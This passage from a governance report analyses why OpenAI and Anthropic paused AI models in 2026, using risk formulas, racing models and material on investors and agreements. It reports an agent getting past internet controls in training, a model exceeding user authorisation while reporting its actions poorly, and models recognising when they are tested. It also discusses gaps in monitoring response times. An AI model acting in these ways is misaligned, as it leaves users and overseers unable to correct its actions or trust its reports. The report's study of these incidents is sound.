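The new model properly finishes 26 more tasks and oversteps four more times. A company should prefer it only if an average overstep does less harm than 6.5 finished tasks do good. That may be true if most oversteps involve reading the wrong calendar, but a single deleted database could outweigh thousands of finished tasks. A company that withholds the new model shows that it thinks an average overstep does more harm than 6.5 finished tasks do good, at least while it thinks it can soon build something better. Poor reporting increases the harm, because users cannot correct an overstep they don't know about.

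OpenAI published no such figures for GPT-6.1 Astra. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision but pointed out that outsiders could not tell how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. If a later version passed them, OpenAI would still need to show that the improvement held in new situations.

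OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the clearest evidence of risk appetite among the company's cases. The model was finished and had a commercial advantage over its predecessors. OpenAI's stated reason for withholding it was a problem with its everyday behaviour, unrelated to the severe harms in the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, by contrast, the company had launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts. But agents that can use people's files and accounts can do more damage than a chatbot that flatters them, so OpenAI might have withheld Astra by its 2025 standards as well.

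### OpenAI's new evidence requirements

The same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but the company called that an aspiration and admitted that AI developers could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines included blocking thresholds for models that recognise when they are being tested, and tamper-proof records of agents' activity. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment.

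OpenAI's November policy filled some of that gap by requiring the reviews described earlier, before internal use and before release. It also requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. The company accepts that this will slow its releases, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

These requirements could reduce risk more than any of the pauses, because they apply to every model and have no end date. They could also become a formality, because a team that has to write a safety case will nearly always produce one. The requirement limits risk only if reviewers sometimes reject these cases.

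### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was holding back its own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers train, test and protect their models, and is not a fixed probability. He thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small", though never zero. He opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but thinks developers must slow down enough to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

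The essay is a rare public statement of a chief executive's appetite for risk, but its promise would be hard to enforce. Amodei does not say how small "very small" is. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei explains neither why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely nor why he would notice if that stopped being true. Anthropic's directors could make the promise more useful by asking him now which test results or incidents would change his mind.

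Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes a narrower pause, in which Anthropic postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. Customers kept the models they already had, including recent updates to Mythos and Fable.

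Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company will spend the time protecting its model weights from theft and improving alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

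Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would halve its lead. But starting six weeks late may delay the launch by less than that, since staff can prepare data and plan experiments in the meantime. The open-ended pause on releases could reduce the lead much more, depending on how long it lasts and how good the unreleased models are.

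### The cases compared

| Case | What prompted it | Who decided | What the developer withheld | How long | Commercial cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Staff warning about biological weapons | Amodei | General release | About a week | Slightly later launch in a competitive month | Tests found less capability than staff feared |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Hacking ability | Not disclosed | General release, but not partner access | About two months | Not disclosed | Release of Fable 5 with safeguards |
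| Astra slowdown, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber ability; Hugging Face breach | Not disclosed | Some training and internal use; release until safeguards were ready | Two weeks for some training, longer for other work | "Great cost", no figure | Work resumed as it met new security rules |
| OpenAI training pause, September 2026 | Agent got past internet controls | Not disclosed | Training, evaluation and tool use of top models | 11 days | Competitive cost, no figure | Training resumed with the internet blocked |
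| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeding authorisation; poor reporting to users | Not disclosed | General release | Open-ended | Loss of a more persistent model | OpenAI set no release date |
| OpenAI evidence requirements, November 2026 | Rising capabilities and earlier incidents | Not disclosed | Any model without enough evidence | Permanent | Slower releases | No end planned |
| Anthropic pause, November 2026 | Weak safeguards against misuse; higher standards for training | Not disclosed; Amodei announced it | General release of new advanced models; pre-training of the next one | Open-ended for releases, at least six weeks for training | "Costly delays", no figure | Training due to start in January |

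In the second half of 2026, the developers held models back more often and at earlier stages. In the two older cases, Anthropic withheld only general release. From August, both companies also interrupted training or internal use, which suggests that they had come to see models as dangerous even when customers had no access to them.

### Whether appetite fell

A delay can mean that a company has become less willing to take risks, that its models have become more dangerous, or that waiting has become cheaper. A formula shows why these are hard to tell apart. The company should wait if *w* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *H* is the harm a disaster would cause, *d* is the amount by which a delay would cut the disaster's probability, and *C* is what the delay would cost the company. The weight the company gives to each dollar of harm is *w*, which ranges from 0 if it does not care to 1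 if it cares as much as the victims do.

In the worked example earlier in the report, a disaster caused $2tn of harm, of which the company lost $500bn. A company that cared only about its own losses would have a *w* of 0.25. Suppose a delay would cut the probability of disaster from 0.5% to 0.3%, which removes $4bn of expected harm. If the delay costs $3bn, a company that waits must have a *w* above 0.75, so it gives considerable weight to outsiders. If the delay costs $100m, a *w* of 0.025 is enough, and even a selfish company would wait. A delay is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its cost, which neither company has published in any of these cases.

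A lower appetite for risk raises *w*, a more dangerous model usually raises *d*, and a delay with smaller drawbacks lowers *C*. Any of these changes makes waiting more likely.

There is good evidence that the risk rose. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. When Astra approached that level in August, the company slowed down much as its existing rule required. The September pause came after OpenAI learned that a control was weaker than it had believed, which raised its estimate of the risk from the models it was already training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) likewise argued that developers needed to be more prudent because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

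The evidence that risk appetite fell is weaker. Anthropic raised its standards in November without an incident forcing it to. OpenAI abandoned a model it could have kept training, and in August it adopted measures that went beyond its framework. But a company that discovers its test environments leak should demand better ones even if it is as willing to take risks as before. Anthropic had also loosened its commitments in February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional promise to keep risk acceptable.

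Developers may also have lost little by waiting. The most capable models use a lot of computing power for each request, so a developer that could not serve everyone would give up little by limiting access to a few partners. That could explain part of the Mythos restriction, although Anthropic gave hacking as its reason. Limited computing power explains the training pauses less well, because a developer short of chips would not want to pause training unless it could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

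Reputation is also a plausible motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June call for a slowdown came days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1tn. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision one day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing is suggestive, but The Wall Street Journal broke that story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. Anthropic's November pause fits this explanation less well, because the company had already sold its shares and was telling new investors to expect delays.

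Government pressure on OpenAI increased in the autumn. California sued the company over what the state called a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and OpenAI had agreed to outside assessments under an accord with the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to be seen slowing down, which may help explain the November requirements but not the August slowdown, which came months before the suit.

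Both companies say that waiting hurt them commercially. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to choose without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Both companies have an interest in exaggerating the sacrifice, especially while they are asking for rules that would bind their competitors. Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts near-term losses to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has less choice than it appears.

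On balance, higher risk explains most of the change, and at least some of the delays would probably have made sense for a purely self-interested company. It is still unclear whether risk appetite also fell.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct way to test whether a developer has become more cautious or its models more dangerous would be to assess an older model by the new standards. If OpenAI's current reviewers would reject a model that the company released in 2025, with the safeguards it had then, the company has become more cautious. If they would approve it, the newer models are probably just more dangerous. Reviewers would need to judge the old model on what its developer knew at the time, so that hindsight doesn't affect the result.

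The risk that remains in the models a company releases is also a guide to its risk appetite. If its appetite has fallen, this residual risk should fall from one model to the next. If its appetite is unchanged and its models are more capable, residual risk should stay about the same while delays get longer. Anthropic's Risk Reports allow only a rough comparison, because they describe risk in words such as "very unlikely", which can cover a tenfold change.

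Before delaying a release, a company presumably estimates how much revenue it will lose and which customers may leave. These internal forecasts would show how much it expected the delay to cost. An executive who approved a delay after reading a forecast of $3bn in lost sales gave up much more than one who knew the company lacked the chips to launch anyway. Directors can ask for these forecasts, and so can the outside evaluators now working inside both companies, if their access extends to commercial documents.

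Delays that nobody announced would be especially useful for judging whether companies delay to protect their reputations, because a company gets no public credit for them. The way a pause ends is also informative. A developer that restarts when it meets conditions it set beforehand is probably responding to risk. If it restarts the week after a rival's launch with the conditions unmet, it has probably decided that it would lose too much by waiting longer. The September training pause looks reasonably good by this test, because OpenAI published its conditions before it resumed. Anthropic's release pause will be harder to judge unless the company says what it is waiting for.

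### Whether any board acted

No public account of these cases shows a board ordering a delay. Amodei made the decision about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained why the company was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, and Amodei announced Anthropic's November measures. The person who explains a decision hasn't always made it, so directors may have been involved without anyone saying so.

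Anthropic's directors could have pressed for higher standards months before Amodei wrote about them, or they could have done nothing except receive a briefing. The same events would be just as likely either way. Barez responded to the GPT-6.1 Astra decision by asking for a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it, and for independent oversight so that such choices do not depend on a company's voluntary process.

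These cases therefore show that managers will sometimes hold back a model they could profitably launch. They do not show what happens when managers want to launch and the board does not, which is the situation OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's trust exist to handle.

### Models kept inside the company

Withholding a model from the public does not remove its risk, and some risks may be greater inside the company. OpenAI's July and September incidents both involved models in training or testing, when no customer could use them. Internal deployment then gives a model more access. According to IT之家, OpenAI's staff can let a model use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

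Suppose, using invented figures, that one agent session in ten million goes seriously wrong. Customers run 100 million sessions, and each serious failure does $100,000 of damage because the agent can reach only one person's accounts. The expected damage is 10 × $100,000, or $1m. The developer's staff run only 100,000 sessions, but a failure there could expose the model's weights or corrupt its successor, at a cost of $1bn. The expected damage is 0.01 × $1bn, or $10m. In this example, cancelling the public release would remove only about a tenth of the total expected damage.

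Better monitoring reduces the internal risk, but people still have to act on the alerts. Under targets set for August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the possible breach is serious, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but an agent could have most of an hour before anyone gives that order, which is a long time for a model that can find unknown flaws in software.

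A delayed release may even increase internal use. Staff still want the best model available, and a developer that cannot sell it has more computing power left to run it for research. If staff use the model to build its successor, any hidden fault could carry over into a more capable system. Anthropic plans to experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses its newest models to develop more powerful ones, and Amodei wants legislation to extend the wait to 60 to 90 days. The longer wait seems better supported, since testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months.

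## How rivals and investors change the risk developers accept

A developer that delays a model gives its competitors time to catch up and must still pay most of its bills while it waits. Two boards with the same attitude to risk may therefore decide differently if one's company has a close rival or large debts. Researchers have modelled the pressure from rivals mathematically, and Anthropic's stock market listing has made the financial pressure easier to see.

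### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

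A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are close in ability, and taking more risk can easily decide the race.

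Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.9, its score would be 0.6. B could beat that with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5), so B would race. A therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.8, which raises its score to 0.7. B could now win only with a safety level below 0.4, which would be worth less to it than the 0.4 it gets from letting A win, so B gives up. A wins with a 20% chance of disaster, whereas without B it could have chosen complete safety and lost nothing.

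When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If A's lead were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the risk of disaster would be 80%. If the lead stayed at 0.4 but enmity rose to 1, the risk would be 60%.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ set at 2, averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

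| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by taking risks. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

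Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' positions makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its position plans for an average race. If it learns that a rival is just behind, it has a strong reason to drop precautions it would otherwise have kept.

Armstrong and colleagues make three assumptions that don't fit AI companies well, and correcting each one makes caution more attractive than their model implies. They assume a single race with one winner, but developers release new models every few months and a company in second place can still earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so losing one round is less serious than in the model. They also assume that precautions only slow a team down, although customers may pay more for an agent that stays within its instructions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out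 a third assumption, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. That would be true of human extinction, but if one company's model wiped a hospital's records, that company would suffer most.

Other corrections would raise the estimated risk instead. No developer can make a model completely safe, however much it spends, and the losers' models can also be dangerous, as the incidents during training and testing in 2026 showed. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts. The direction of each effect is more useful, especially the result that a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

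*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even the threat of a very large disaster would not make everyone slow down in a race where the winner gains a sizeable advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe. A company that would suffer equally whoever caused the catastrophe gains little protection by letting a rival go first, however bad the catastrophe is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in the racer's own interest, arguing that people overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The two papers differ mainly over whether one competitor's restraint can change what the others do.

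### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

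These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming less protective than its least careful rival, but they allow it to come close. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival's safeguards stop 80% of the groups trying to build a weapon, while OpenAI's stop 99.5%. If OpenAI lowered its figure to 85%, it would still be more protective than the rival. But a group that fails with one model can try the other. If the safeguards work independently, the share of groups that get help from at least one model would rise from 20.4% to 32%. OpenAI could satisfy the comparison with its rival and still fail the condition about overall risk, so directors should ask for this combined share whenever executives propose an adjustment.

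Judging releases by marginal risk can also loosen standards gradually. A company that considers only what its model adds to existing dangers will count every earlier release as part of the background. If ten releases in a row each increase the existing risk by 10%, the total rises to about 2.6 times its original level. The reasoning is sound for each decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available, but it fails as a rule for the industry because nobody is responsible for the total.

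Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 because of its rivals. Under earlier versions, the company promised not to release a model it judged too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article. Anthropic replaced it with the Risk Reports and industry-wide recommendations described earlier, a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding, and outside expert review in certain cases.

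Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, had expressed a similar doubt in *We're Not Ready* (2023), writing that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him but was less certain that a partial pause would be good. The worry is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may end up in front.

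Whether that worry justifies continuing depends on how likely the company is to lose its lead and how much more dangerous it would be for a rival to lead. Suppose the company puts the risk of disaster at 2% while it leads and 6% if a rival does, and a pause would cut its own 2% to 1%. If *q* is the chance that the pause loses it the lead, the risk after a pause is (1 − *q*) + 6*q*, or 1 + 5*q*, per cent. The pause reduces the risk only if *q* is below 20%. But if the rival is as careful as the company was before the pause, the risk if the rival leads is also 2%, so the risk after a pause is 1 + *q* per cent, which is never above 2%. Because every developer can tell itself that it is the careful one, and they cannot all be right, a board should ask for evidence about the rival before it accepts this argument.

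Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, and made a similar accusation in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its AI Safety Levels, which set stricter protections for more dangerous models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes how the company had promised in 2023 to define the fourth level before it reached the third. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the version of its policy containing that promise in October 2024, and later that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. But it had not published the detailed warning signs that the original promise also covered.

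The charge about version 3.0 is more serious. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and competition from less careful companies was foreseeable when Anthropic made it. The company dropped the promise in the same month that it raised $30bn at a valuation of $380bn. In Anthropic's defence, staff bound by a rigid promise can be tempted to decide that a dangerous model falls just short of a threshold, and changing a policy openly is better than keeping it and evading it. Anthropic also delayed its next model in November 2026, though no such promise required it to. But outsiders can no longer point to a rule that requires the company to stop.

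### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, published in late October 2026, devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX had devoted 38 pages to its own risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also said new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

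Anthropic told investors that it might sometimes make the wrong decision about a launch. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release, and it cannot guarantee that it will identify every capability it should restrict. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, quote an earlier draft in which Anthropic says that models' possible awareness of its evaluations is "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety.

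Investors also learned that safety might cost them money. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the draft warned that the founders' control could lead to decisions "that may conflict with" the company's financial interests, even in the long term. Anthropic also described the returns on its safety work as unclear. But Zvi, who read the full prospectus, thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In Zvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would let evaluators work inside the company but would slow down further only if the whole industry did. It also told them that AI that improves AI was central to its business, and that it would lose to rivals without it.

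About five weeks later, Anthropic announced a pause without waiting for the rest of the industry, which was more cautious than a reader of the prospectus would have expected. Investors who had bought shares in the offering bore part of the cost.

Despite the warnings, Anthropic raised $81.3bn, and its shares closed 17.1% above the offer price on their first day, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. These figures are weak evidence of how likely investors think extinction is. Zvi notes that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Shares in a supermarket would too, so an investor choosing between the two has no financial reason to value Anthropic less because of this risk. Share prices are a better guide to what investors think about smaller accidents, which could ruin one company without ruining others.

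### Why fixed costs make delay expensive

Anthropic rents most of its computing power under long contracts, some running ten years, that it mostly cannot cancel. Its prospectus lists commitments of $110bn to Amazon, $114.5bn to Google, $44.9bn to Microsoft and $120.5bn to SpaceX's AI business, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The newspaper puts the total at roughly $500bn, and Zvi at about $800bn. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, mostly pay for what they use, and many can leave at any time.

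A fixed computing bill makes delay more expensive because waiting doesn't reduce the bill. Suppose a new model would bring in revenue of $3bn a month and use $2bn of computing power a month (these figures are invented). If the developer pays for computing only when it uses it, a month's delay costs $1bn in profit. If it has to pay the $2bn anyway, the delay costs $3bn. Using the idle chips to serve customers of an older model would reduce that loss, but probably not to $1bn.

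This can change a board's decision even if its appetite for risk stays the same. In the previous section's example, a delay removed $4bn of expected harm, a quarter of which fell on the company. A board that cared only about the company's losses would pay up to $1bn for that delay. It would be barely willing to wait under the flexible contract and would launch under the fixed one.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX will cost about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, during a six-week release delay Anthropic would owe about $4.3bn under this contract alone to SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI. Anthropic could still use the chips to run existing products or safety tests, so it would not waste all of that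 money.

Anthropic can afford a short delay. It had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale, and its third-quarter revenue of $16.8bn exceeded its revenue for the first half of the year. A long delay is more dangerous because it could drive customers away while the bills continue. Zvi describes a rough patch in the third quarter, when customers disliked some of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people, and links it to slower growth. If customers respond that quickly to which company has the best model, falling six months behind could cost Anthropic far more than six months of computing bills.

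Large fixed costs can also make executives bolder if the company gets into financial trouble. Anthropic has warned that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, NDTV Profit reports. Shareholders of a company close to default have little left to lose, so they may prefer a risky launch that could save it over a delay that probably won't.

### Going public and staying private

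Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, so they cannot directly force a launch, but they can sell their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock, and it shrinks the savings of employees who already hold shares. AI shares fell sharply after Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Executives who saw that fall know how investors might react to the next delay.

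Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some protection when they weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, their duties to shareholders would have made it hard to refuse such a high price. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the effect on the public. Anthropic's directors could use the same freedom to defend a costly delay, but it doesn't require them to delay. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in the same article that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive.

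A listing could also make a company more careful, because it has to publish its accounts and answer investors' questions. Gadinis expects listed companies to disclose much more, partly because they want investors to trust them. Investors have reasons to ask about safety. In *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said the immediate question was what misbehaving models meant for AI companies' ability to grow. An investor with that concern would want a short delay that prevented a costly accident, but probably not one that mainly protected people outside the company.

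OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Altman has signalled that the company will not list while safety risks are mounting. The Paypers reports that it may list as early as 2027. Staying private spares OpenAI quarterly reports and a daily share price, but it still has to raise money. In October it was seeking investors at a valuation of $1.25tn, excluding the new money. According to one source, it told them that growth had sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and that annualised revenue would rise from $50bn to $70bn by the end of the year. The Wall Street Journal later reported that revenue was still about $50bn at the end of November. A company that has promised investors that kind of growth has a strong reason to launch its next model on time, even if it is private.

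### Accidents and lost trust

Developers fear accidents partly for commercial reasons, and this fear makes them more cautious. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt Anthropic's business by causing public backlash and sweeping regulation. Each developer therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others behave.

That shared interest is a weak incentive for any one company. Suppose a serious incident at one of five developers would cost each of them $20bn in lost sales and stricter rules. A developer that removes a 1% chance of causing such an incident saves itself $200m and its four rivals $800m. If the safeguard costs $500m, no developer has a financial reason to buy it, even though it is worth $1bn to the five together. A common standard could solve this, since each company would pay for its own safeguard and benefit from the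 other four.

In many industries, insurers also push companies to be careful by charging more for higher risks or refusing to cover them. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The lack of cover means Anthropic would bear more of its own losses, which should encourage caution, but it also means that no insurer inspects the company's safeguards and sets a premium based on what it finds.

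### Proposals to slow the race together

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers slow down together. He wrote that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom", and argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. Under his plan, developers would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach a global agreement.

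Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, who could check whether a company was following its stated practices. Such checks matter because a developer has little reason to slow down if it suspects that its rivals are secretly speeding up. Altman soon announced that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is modest evidence that restraint can spread from one competitor to another, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

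The broader agreement is harder to reach. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also backed the proposal. But Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, compared the call to a Cold War playbook. Amodei had also argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Such restrictions might preserve the American lead that would make a slowdown safer for American companies, but they give China little reason to join one.

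Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it considered its best model. According to Dagens PS, the company said its call for a slowdown mostly concerned future models that could fully automate AI research. The distinction is coherent, but it let Anthropic call for restraint without giving up the model it was about to sell.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A leading company can lose less from a slowdown than its rivals, and may even benefit if the agreement preserves its lead. The proposal could still be right, but this incentive is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the pace.

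OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company calls for evolving limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. It wants the first criteria to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. Shared limits would make a pause like OpenAI's in September less of a competitive disadvantage, because a rival that reached the same threshold would also have to stop.

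OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing between four equally likely options. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for later models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has not proposed a first limit or a date.

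Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer at the limit could use that later stage of training to keep making its model more capable without breaking the rule. In September, OpenAI's agent got past the company's internet controls during reinforcement learning, so the limit might move work towards a stage that developers already struggle to control.

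OpenAI's figures support part of Kaplan's case. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit slightly stricter than GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in between. Perplexity has tracked progress better since GPT-5.3, so it may be more useful now than it would have been before.

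Comparing companies' scores is also difficult because they divide text into pieces in different ways. Suppose one model splits a word into two pieces and gives each a 1 in 2 chance, while another treats the word as one piece and gives it a 1 in 4 chance. Both predict the word equally well, but their perplexities per piece are 2 and 4. Microsoft's AI chief has said that developers' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind have pointed out that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

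Publishing such figures could make the race worse. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model such knowledge usually increases the danger. The teams in that model cannot make agreements, however, and real developers would need a common measure to agree on a limit. Evaluators could reduce the problem by publicly confirming that a company was below the limit and had the required safeguards, while keeping its exact scores private.

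The other large companies have different interests in an agreement. A slowdown would affect Google in several ways, because it competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and expects to collect $114.5bn from it for computing power. Hassabis's support for Amodei's call did not commit Google to any particular limit.

Neither Mark Zuckerberg of Meta nor Jensen Huang of Nvidia was among the supporters whom Alberto and The Business Times named. Alberto expects other developers to struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreement would give Meta time to catch up if it capped capability, because the leaders would reach the cap first, but it would keep Meta behind if it limited everyone's rate of progress. Nvidia sells chips to companies throughout the industry, so it would probably lose sales if developers trained fewer large models. It would also lose customers in China under Amodei's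 restrictions on chip exports.

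## What law and audit require of boards

Competition and long computing contracts give a board reasons to accept more risk. The law encourages caution, but mostly by regulating what directors know and what the company publishes. Very few legal rules set a limit on how much risk an AI model may pose.

### The duty of oversight

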